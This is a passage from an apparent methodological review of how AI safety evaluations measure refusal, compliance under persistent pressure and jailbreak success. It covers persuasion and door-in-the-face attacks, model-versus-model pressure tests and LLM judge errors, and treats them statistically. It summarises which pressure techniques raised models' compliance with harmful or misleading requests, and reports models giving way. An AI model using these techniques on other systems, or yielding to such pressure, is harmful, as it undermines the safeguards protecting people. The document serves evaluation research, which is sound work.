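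They tested the method with three kinds of attack on two models, using 159 HarmBench prompts. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Predictions from the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is a prompt's observed success rate and k is the number of attempts, had an average error of 12 points and were usually too low. For any prompt that failed all 100 attempts, p is 0, so the formula predicts no successes. But a prompt with a one in 500 chance of success per attempt would probably fail all 100, and would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts about 86% of the time.

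Rankings can change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The same reversal could happen when comparing providers, so a tester who tries each request once and a tester who tries it 15 times could rank two providers in opposite orders without either being wrong.

### Whose refusals go into the denominator

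Providers refuse different requests, so their conditional override rates are based on different prompts, as with systems A and B. For part of *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took prompts from public test sets and kept, for each of six models, those that the model refused on some tries and answered on others. The resulting denominators ranged from 9 prompts for one model to 144 for another. This method is a sensible way to find out whether pressure changes a given model's behaviour, but it would be a poor way to rank the six models because each faced different prompts.

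The simplest remedy is to use the final compliance rate, which is calculated over all requests and so has the same denominator for every system. It suits most comparisons, but it does not distinguish a system that refuses at first and then complies under pressure from one that never refused.

To compare how easily systems' refusals can be overridden, a tester can count only the prompts that every system initially refused. This makes the comparison fair but can leave fewer prompts. If the most permissive of five systems refuses 60% of the list, the shared set can contain at most 60% of the prompts, and probably the most blatant ones. Adding a sixth, even more permissive system could change the rates of the other five, even though those systems have not changed. It is therefore best to publish the override rate on the shared prompts next to the final compliance rate, with the number of shared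 prompts.

Neither remedy deals with refusals that would have changed anyway. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models 20 times each, at several randomness settings and with no pressure. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label among refusal, partial help and compliance. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, 5% to 12% did, partly because the judge was inconsistent. (In the five-version rewording test, two larger models had shown no such changes, so this may be mostly a problem of small models or of borderline prompts. Larsen found that requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.)

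Override tests start with requests that a model has refused, and some of these may succeed on a second try by chance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 100 requests each time it is asked. It will refuse about 80 of them at first. If the tester repeats those 80 word for word, the model will answer about 16, which gives a conditional override rate of 20% without any pressure. A test therefore needs a control group in which the tester only repeats the request. The effect of the pressure is the difference between the override rates with pressure and in the control group.

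### When another model applies the pressure

Testers often use a language model to play the persistent user, because it can adapt to each reply and run hundreds of conversations cheaply. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and xAI's Grok 4.20 as both testers and tested models. The tester had five turns to get the tested model to write a persuasive essay against an established scientific or historical fact. The six topics were creationism, a flat earth, denial of human-caused climate change, the dangers of vaccines, innate racial differences in intelligence, and Holocaust denial. Each combination of tester, tested model and topic had ten conversations, for a total of 540. The table gives the share of conversations in which the tested model wrote such an essay at any turn.

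| Tested model | Grok as tester | Qwen as tester | Opus as tester | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 15% | 17% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5% | 28% | 40% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 58% | 65% | 51% |

The models ranked in the same order under all three testers, which is good evidence that the order is real for these topics. But how often a model wrote an essay depended heavily on the tester. Opus wrote one in 30% of conversations when Grok applied the pressure, and Qwen did so in 40% when Opus applied it. If one laboratory had tested Opus using Grok and another had tested Qwen using Opus, Qwen would have looked easier to override.

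Some of the difference arose because the testers did not always take part. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether each tester had actually asked for the essay in its first message. Grok always had, Opus had in 97% of cases on average, and Qwen in 73%. Qwen made the request in only 43% of its conversations about race and intelligence and in none of those about Holocaust denial, where a zero therefore shows only that the tester refused. However, the experiment's only Holocaust-denial essay came from a conversation that Qwen ran, so either Qwen asked later or the check missed something. A limit on output length also cut off some of Opus's messages mid-sentence, so its figures as a tester may be too low.

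Some essays in the study did not follow a refusal, although its title refers to overriding guardrails. Opus wrote an essay in reply to the first message in 17% of its conversations. Excluding those, about 41% of its conversations ended in an essay, compared with 51% overall. Across all three tested models, the share of conversations with an essay rose from 6% after the first turn to 22% after the second and 26% after the third, and the last two turns added only about two points. If the turns were independent attempts with a 6% chance each, the share would have risen more steadily, to 12% after the second turn and 17% after the third. Turns in one conversation are not independent, so the formula for repeated independent attempts does not apply to them.

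How worrying the 51% is also depends on the topics. Of the 92 essays that Opus wrote, 76 were on creationism, the flat earth or climate change. A debating student might well want an essay like these, and people disagree about whether a model should refuse to write them. Opus wrote none on Holocaust denial. Some essays included a note that the text was one-sided, or were written in the voice of a fictional character, and the judge (Qwen again) counted these as successes. A stricter judge would have lowered the rates most on the milder topics.

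The measured override rate depends on the tester as well as the tested model. Nogueira and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B with five different testers, and the average override rate ranged from 10% with an old, small model to 40% with Opus. Within the Qwen3.5 family, a tester about 100 times larger than the smallest did hardly any better. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* reports a control in which DeepSeek-V3, a model that does not reason at length before replying, replaced the reasoning models as the tester and received the same instructions. Only four of 900 replies reached the highest harm score. A low override rate may therefore reflect a weak tester, so a comparison needs at least one system known to give way, to check that the tester can succeed.

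### The same pressure can work in opposite directions

Jordan's main experiment suggests that systems that resist one kind of pressure do not necessarily resist others. It tested a technique psychologists call door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. This modestly raises the chance that people agree to the smaller request. Jordan tried it on nine models from three providers, with 60 items and ten repeats of each. The smaller request was to name one institution of a given type that, in the model's opinion, deserved a given criticism. Two judge models had to agree before a reply counted as compliance. The table shows how often each model complied with the same small request in three situations.

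| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request | Change from asking directly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
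| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be due to chance, but the other seven are statistically significant. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved similarly when asked directly, but after refusing the larger request, Opus 5 complied about two-thirds of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. GPT-5.6 sol complied twice as often as Opus 5 when asked directly, but less often than Opus 5 after the larger request. No single figure describes Anthropic's models, because Haiku 4.5's compliance rate changed in the opposite direction from the other four.

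The choice of baseline matters here too. All nine models were less likely to comply after an ordinary factual question. If Jordan had compared the technique with that condition instead of with asking directly, the conclusion would have changed for five of them. Haiku 4.5, for example, would have appeared to give way, because it complied 13.8% of the time with the technique and 0.3% of the time after the factual question.

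Jordan counted every conversation, including the few in which the model had not refused the larger request, so that all the models had the same denominator. Excluding those few would have lowered Opus 5's gain only slightly, to 33.7 points.

These items are also much milder than the requests in most safety tests, and Jordan had kept only those that Opus 5 refused at least once in four tries. On the prompts from public test sets, the technique did not significantly increase any model's compliance, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of those prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, models answered 263 on every try. These answers don't count as overrides because the models never supplied what they had refused. A tester who lets the request become milder during a conversation can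 easily count such replies as successes, unless the judge compares the final answer with the original request.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found a more uniform effect in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tested seven principles of persuasion, including authority, scarcity and commitment (the tendency to act consistently with what one has already done), on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The requests asked for help making six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19.

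Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. Compliance with the controls ranged from 19% to 57%, depending on the principle they were matched to. Persuasive prompts based on unity (a sense of shared identity) succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 23% for their own controls, but the controls for social proof succeeded 57% of the time. A tester who compared the persuasive prompts only with each other would therefore have confused the effect of the principle with that of the surrounding text. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles.

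Meincke and colleagues used a pilot to choose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the 35.3% doesn't estimate how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. Persuasion can make the most difference on such requests. Its effect could be much smaller on requests that a model refuses every time, which include most of the requests that matter for serious harm.

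All three of these models were also in Jordan's experiment. Haiku 4.5 became more compliant under persuasion but less compliant after a refused larger request. The two studies also used different requests, so the kind of pressure may not explain the whole difference. Within Jordan's experiment, retreating to a smaller request had no clear effect on GPT-5 mini, while the commitment technique roughly doubled the share of its replies that were not refusals. A provider could therefore look firm or weak depending on which technique a tester picked.

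Yang and colleagues put 13 forms of pressure on eight models and found that the form made almost no difference. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition. In a statistical model of when the AI models gave way, leaving out the type of task reduced the measure of fit by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the identity of the AI model and 0.009 for the form of pressure. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Jordan and Meincke and colleagues, who changed the course of the conversation or its whole setting. Yang and colleagues' 13 forms all pushed the same claim in the same words and differed only in what came before it. Their tasks were also factual questions, puzzles and matters of opinion rather than harmful requests. The large effect of the task does carry over, though. The models gave way on 1.3% of well-established facts and 77% of personal choices,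 a far wider gap than any change of tone produced.

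## Deciding whether a reply counts as a refusal

To calculate any of these rates, a tester has to label every reply. Curt refusals and complete answers are easy to label, but many replies fall between the two.

### Replies between refusal and full help

The table shows how three simple rules would label six possible replies to a request for dangerous instructions. The first rule is based on whether the reply contains refusal wording, such as an apology, the second on whether it contains any part of what the user asked for, and the third on whether it contains anything a wrongdoer could use.

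| Reply | Refusal wording | Any part delivered | Usable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apology, then full instructions | Refusal | Help | Help |
| Full instructions with a disclaimer | Help | Help | Help |
| Some of the dangerous steps | Help | Help | Help |
| An overview without the dangerous details | Help | Help | Refusal |
| A harmless alternative | Help | Refusal | Refusal |
| Nothing, or garbled text | Help | Refusal | Refusal |

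The rules agree on only two of the six replies. A binary label also treats one dangerous step the same as a complete set of instructions. Some testers therefore use a scale, but they still have to choose a cut-off to get a rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses five levels, from explicit refusal to full compliance. It counts a reply as harmful if it falls in the middle level, which covers some relevant information with heavy caveats, or in either of the two levels above. Instructions that would fail in practice still count as harmful if the reply attempts to comply, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted only content that would be useful in practice.

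Empty replies can be misclassified. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the judge in Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' study marked as harmful some replies that contained only an end-of-text marker. Huang and colleagues noticed this and removed those replies. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing models that handle several media, puts empty replies in their own category. It reports one refusal rate of 71% and warns against reading the other 29% as full compliance. An empty reply may also mean that a provider's filter blocked the answer.

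### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5. The model can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something safer. In the final stage of training, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two, so a clearly unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little.

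OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. The test is now whether the reply would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an older model trained to refuse, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5's replies were safe 9 percentage points more often on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and 10 points more often on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. The version trained on safe completions was safer on requests with mixed uses and about as safe on malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests were also more helpful, by more than one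 point on a four-point scale.

A provider can refuse harmful requests less often than another and still be safer, because it gives harmful help less often. Suppose system E refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful help with the other 10. System F refuses 60, answers 35 with a safe overview, and gives harmful help with 5.

Safe completions also complicate override tests. If F begins with a safe overview and adds the dangerous details when the user insists, a conditional override rate would leave that conversation out because F never refused. The final compliance rate would include it, but only if the judge can tell a safe overview from a dangerous one, which is much harder than detecting an apology.

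### Phrase lists and trained classifiers

The cheapest way to detect refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This is fast and always gives the same label to the same text. But it misses refusals in unexpected words, and it counts an apology followed by instructions as a refusal. Zhou and colleagues tried a phrase detector alongside their main judge, Claude. The detector labelled under 1% of replies unsafe, far fewer than Claude did, and missed most of the softer refusals. Phrase lists are still used, for example for the results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page, though the lab keeps the full replies so that others can grade them again.

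A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise harmful replies. It can recognise a harmful reply even if the reply includes an apology, but it may do badly on replies unlike its examples. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four classifiers on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies that people had labelled. Another model then rewrote the replies as stories, and a person confirmed that the correct labels had not changed.

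| Classifier | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Harmful replies missed as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |

One reply accounts for 2%, so the small differences mean little. But HarmBench's classifier missed 12 more harmful replies when they were written as stories. If one provider's models tend to answer in a literary style, a classifier like this would make them look safer.

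*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested automatic judges on harder cases, using replies that four open-weight models gave under attack and that one judge had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these replies and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, were right only slightly more than half the time.

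The first judge had already removed the plain refusals, which are easy to label, so that result does not measure the judges' accuracy in an ordinary test. The result matters most for tests that try each request many times and stop at the first flagged reply. In one comparison, the attack that relied on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

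Classifiers can disagree about individual replies and still give similar totals. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared three classifiers with the one used in its main experiments. They agreed with it on 85% to 91% of replies to harmful requests, and the measured compliance rate of the paper's own safeguard ranged from 1.96% to 2.82% depending on the classifier. The safeguard works by any of these measurements, but the range is too wide to rank two providers with true rates of 2% and 2.5% if each is measured with a different classifier.

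### Language models as judges

Many testers now give a general-purpose language model the request, the reply and a rubric (written rules for labelling), and have it label the reply. This kind of judge can apply detailed definitions without special training, but its agreement with people varies a good deal. Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues checked judges of text replies. *SARSteer* (2025) and *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) concern models that also take audio or video, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests simulated counselling.

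The table includes Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Kappa equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If 95% of replies are refusals, a judge that labels everything a refusal agrees with people 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

| Study | Replies checked | Agreement with people | Kappa |
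|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 95% | 0.86 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 185 | not given | 0.86 |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 91% | 0.81 |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* (five judges voting) | 500 | 90% | 0.78 |
| *MUSE* (any help or refusal) | 140 | not given | 0.57 |
| *MHSafeEval* | 100 | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |

In *MHSafeEval*, the judge and the experts agreed fairly often, but the low kappas imply that they would have agreed on roughly two-thirds or more of the replies by chance.

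A judge can have a high kappa and still make errors that mostly go one way. The judge in *SARSteer* missed 3 of 186 harmful replies (2%) but flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones (14%) as harmful because of their topic rather than their content. In *MUSE*, people agreed with only 58% of the judge's labels of full compliance. Both judges therefore made systems look less safe than they were.

Judges also do worse on finer distinctions. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two language models judged the same 140 replies. They agreed on whether the reply complied in 95% of cases, but gave the same score for the degree of refusal in only 41%. Li and colleagues' judge was less reliable at recognising when a model had offered a harmless alternative (kappa 0.61) than at labelling compliance.

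The accuracy of a language model as a judge also depends on the topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. A provider whose failures are mostly bad financial advice would therefore look safer than it is.

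### Panels and people

A panel of judges can outvote one member's mistake. If three judges each mislabel 20% of replies independently, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is wrong 20% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found strong signs that judges share mistakes. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, and each judge did much worse than normal on replies that the others had mislabelled.

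Human labels are the usual standard, but people also disagree. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, the human annotators agreed with one another (kappa 0.84) only slightly more than the panel agreed with their majority. In *MUSE*, two people agreed less on what counted as full compliance (0.56) than the judge agreed with people (0.61). Li and colleagues' two annotators agreed on every compliance label, but only after three practice rounds in which they revised the rules.

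People can also miss harm that they lack the expertise to recognise. A chemist and a layperson may disagree about whether a list of reagents is useful. Labels depend on the instructions too. Yuan and colleagues' automatic judge applied OpenAI's policy, while the human reviewers used their own judgement without seeing the policy. Both found GPT-5 safer than o3, which makes the result more convincing.

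### Errors that favour one provider

A judge that makes different errors on different providers' replies is a more serious problem for comparisons than one whose errors affect every system equally, because equal errors may leave the ranking unchanged.

An apology can change which reply a language model judges to be safer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges on pairs of replies that were identical except that one began with an apology. A good judge would call every pair a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic reply as safer, while Command R often chose the one without the apology. When the researchers added apologies to one model's replies in a realistic comparison between two models, its win rate moved by up to 15 percentage points. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The judges tested are now old, so the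 size of the effect may have changed.

Judges may also favour their own replies or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using tasks that a program could check, such as writing code that passes a test. As a judge, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. These errors were rare, since it was right 97% of the time overall. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points.

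The bias extends to model families. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge one another's replies to general questions. They compared the support each family got from its own judge with the support it got from the other three, so that a strong family would not look biased for preferring its own good replies. Each family got more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges tended to prefer text they found more predictable, which explained some of the effect.

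Neither study measured refusals, and the evidence from safety tests is weaker. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, rescored its results with each judge alone and found no strong pattern of self-preference, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Gemini was also the least stable of the three judges and agreed least with people. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) nevertheless considers it a conflict of interest when a model judges its own safety or that of a closely related model.

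Researchers can easily avoid this conflict by choosing a judge from a company whose models are not in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues used Claude to judge models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They also had GPT-4o rejudge 250 replies, and the two judges agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply gave harmful help (kappa 0.67). Nogueira and colleagues used Qwen to judge three models, one of which was Qwen, so self-preference could have contributed to the gap between Qwen and Claude. An uninvolved judge may still favour models trained on its own company's output, so a second judge from another company is a useful check.

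Blind labelling helps guard against annotator bias. The annotators in *SARSteer* did not know which model had written a reply, whether a defence was active, or how the automatic judge had labelled it. Annotators who see the judge's label may go along with it, which would inflate the measured agreement. Hiding the model's name works less well when a reply mentions the model's maker or has a familiar style, so testers should remove such mentions where they can.

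### How judge errors change the rate

Two figures describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose the true rate is the share of all replies that give harmful help. The judge flags some of those replies correctly and some of the rest wrongly, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

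Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. Both give harmful help 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. The error rates below follow from the figures in their example.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
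| Observed rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge flags 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 16 = 46% of A's replies as harmful and 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60% of B's. The two systems are equally safe, but their measured rates differ by 14 percentage points because the judge misses more of A's harmful replies and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from an earlier study, in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful help but rarely made this error with other models.

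False positives matter even more when harmful help is rare, as it usually is when testers send leading models direct requests. Suppose a system gives harmful help in 1% of 10,000 replies, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The judge flags 95 of the 100 harmful replies and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The observed rate is based on all 293 flagged replies, so it is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged replies are harmless.

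These errors also make real differences between providers look smaller. If one provider had a true rate of 1% and another had 0.5%, their observed rates would be 2.9% and about 2.5%.

### Correcting the rate

If the judge's error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the last example, (2.93 − 2) / (95 − 2) gives 1%, as it should. In practice the tester has to estimate the error rates by comparing the judge's labels with human ones, and these estimates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include that uncertainty. Let p be the observed rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. If the judge labels n replies, and people label m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones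 to check it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The first term reflects the sampling of replies, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the tester in the example estimated the judge's error rates from 500 harmless and 100 harmful replies. If those estimates were exact, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 0.6% to 1.4%. Allowing for their uncertainty widens it to 0% to about 2.4%. Testing a million more prompts would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-positive rate. Labelling 5,000 harmless replies instead of 500 would narrow it to about 0.4% to 1.6%.

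The judge's error rates need to be estimated separately for each provider, because using one provider's error rates to correct another's refusal rate can widen a false gap between them. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, correcting B's 60% with the error rates for A gives (60 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 73%. A's corrected rate is 50%, so the correction widens a false gap from 14 points to 23.

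*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge's labels reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With uncorrected labels from one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate, and applying the same correction to both models widened this false deficit to 33 points. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. The judge's labels for Gemma's answers were barely better than chance, which is too inaccurate for any correction to help much.

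Each provider therefore needs its own hand-labelled sample. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for every model, with intervals. The sample must include replies that the judge did not flag, because checking only flagged replies, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, can reveal false alarms but not misses.

When harmful help is rare, people can check every flagged reply instead. In the example, they would read 293 of the 10,000 replies and discard the 198 false alarms. The five harmful replies that the judge missed would be hard to find among the remaining 9,707. To estimate how many harmful replies the judge misses, testers can add known harmful replies, written in each system's usual style, and count how many it fails to flag.

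## How precise one provider's rate is

Even with a perfect judge, a measured rate depends partly on chance. A different list of similar prompts would have given a slightly different figure, and the same list sent again might too.

### Intervals for a single rate

Suppose a tester sends n independent prompts to a system, which gives harmful help on a share p̂ of them. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

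standard error = √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n]

If the system gives harmful help on 10 of 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval, the normal interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, here from 4.1% to 15.9%. Miller (2024) recommends this interval for language model tests in general in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The interval works well when a test has thousands of questions and models get a sizable share of them wrong.

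The normal interval works badly near 0% and 100%, where most leading systems' rates on direct requests lie. For 2 failures in 100 prompts, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and for no failures it runs from 0% to 0%, implying certainty. The formula gives these results because it uses the measured rate in place of the true one. A system with a true failure rate of 2% has a 13% chance of no failures in 100 prompts, in which case the interval misses the true rate. So the "95%" interval contains that system's true rate only about 87% of the time.

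In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated thousands of small tests with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions per test, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one instead.

Wilson's method keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from the true rate. With z = 1.96, the limits are:

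[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson method uses exact probabilities to calculate a 95% interval. If the true rate were at the upper limit, a tester would have a 2.5% chance of seeing as few failures as they did, and if it were at the lower limit, a 2.5% chance of seeing as many. These intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than necessary.

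The table gives 95% intervals in per cent, with Wilson's first and Clopper-Pearson's in brackets. (Ten prompts cannot produce a rate of 2%.)

| Prompts | 0% measured | 2% measured | 10% measured | 50% measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–27.8 (0–30.8) | – | 1.8–40.4 (0.3–44.5) | 23.7–76.3 (18.7–81.3) |
| 50 | 0–7.1 (0–7.1) | 0.4–10.5 (0.1–10.6) | 4.3–21.4 (3.3–21.8) | 36.6–63.4 (35.5–64.5) |
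| 100 | 0–3.7 (0–3.6) | 0.6–7.0 (0.2–7.0) | 5.5–17.4 (4.9–17.6) | 40.4–59.6 (39.8–60.2) |
| 500 | 0–0.8 (0–0.7) | 1.1–3.6 (1.0–3.6) | 7.7–12.9 (7.5–13.0) | 45.6–54.4 (45.5–54.5) |
| 2,000 | 0–0.2 (0–0.2) | 1.5–2.7 (1.4–2.7) | 8.8–11.4 (8.7–11.4) | 47.8–52.2 (47.8–52.2) |

Subtracting these figures from 100 gives the corresponding figures for refusal rates. A system that refuses 98 of 100 prompts could have a true refusal rate anywhere from 93% to more than 99%. The number of prompts matters much more than the choice between the two methods, except in very small tests.

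### Which prompts, and which replies

These intervals assume one reply to each prompt. Many testers collect several, and it is a mistake to count each reply as a separate observation. To see why, let x be the chance that the system gives harmful help with a particular prompt. A tester draws n prompts and collects k replies to each.

For one prompt, a single reply either gives harmful help or does not, and the variance of that outcome is x(1 − x). The average of k separate replies to the prompt has variance x(1 − x)/k. But x also differs from prompt to prompt, so the averages for different prompts vary by the variance of x plus the mean of x(1 − x)/k. Averaging over n independent prompts divides both parts by n:

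variance of the rate = between-prompt variance / n + within-prompt variance / (nk)

Here the between-prompt variance is the variance of x, and the within-prompt variance is the mean of x(1 − x). Miller uses the same decomposition. More replies per prompt reduce only the within-prompt term, while more prompts reduce both terms.

How much a repeated reply is worth depends on the between-prompt variance as a share of the total. This share, ρ, is also the correlation between two replies to the same prompt. System C in the earlier example always answers the same 20 of 100 requests, so ρ is 1 and repeats add nothing. System D has a 20% chance of answering any request, so ρ is 0 and a repeat is as informative as a new prompt. In general:

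effective sample size = nk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is called the design effect. With 100 prompts, 10 replies to each and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 1,000 replies carry as much information as about 156 independent ones. Even unlimited replies to the same 100 prompts would carry only as much as 100/0.6, or about 167.

A correlation of 0.6 doesn't require extreme behaviour. Suppose that, out of every 100 prompts, a system always helps with 4, helps with another 15 on 40% of tries, and never helps with the other 81. Its true rate is (4 + 15 × 0.4)/100, or 10%. The between-prompt variance is 0.054 and the within-prompt variance is 0.036, which gives a correlation of 0.6. If a tester measures exactly 10% from the 1,000 replies, the tester could report any of three intervals.

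| What the tester treats as random | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent replies | 0.9 points | 8.1–11.9% |
| 100 prompts, with 10 replies to each | 2.4 points | 5.3–14.7% |
| Only the replies, to a fixed list of 100 prompts | 0.6 points | 8.8–11.2% |

The second interval is the right one for estimating how the system treats requests of this kind in general. The third is right for estimating how it would do on the same 100 prompts if the tester kept repeating them, which is useful for checking whether an update has changed its behaviour. The first is too narrow for the general estimate and too wide for the estimate on those 100 prompts.

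The second interval also relies on Miller's assumption that the questions in a test are random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. Testers rarely choose harmful prompts that way, so the interval usually describes an imagined population of prompts that the same people might have produced by the same method.

Testers can calculate the second interval by resampling instead of using a formula. They draw 100 prompts at random from their list of 100, allowing repeats, keep all ten replies to each prompt together, and recalculate the rate. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates forms the interval. Resampling individual replies instead would give roughly the first interval, and resampling replies only within each prompt would give roughly the third. Resampling doesn't work for a test with no failures, because every round would also give zero.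 Bowyer and colleagues found that resampled intervals did poorly in small tests generally.

In the experiment on following a refused request with a smaller one, Jordan resampled by item, with 10,000 rounds. For Claude Opus 5, asking each of the 60 questions ten times instead of once narrowed the interval for the technique's effect from ±12.9 points to ±8.6. With ten questions, each asked ten times, the interval was ±19.4. Asking 60 different questions once each therefore gave a more precise estimate than asking ten questions ten times each.

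A tester who can collect 1,000 replies should therefore send 1,000 different prompts if possible, which would narrow the interval in the example to about ±1.9 points. However, good harmful prompts take longer to write and check than replies take to collect. Repeating prompts is also necessary for measuring how often a persistent user succeeds, but it does much less than adding new prompts to make the average more precise.

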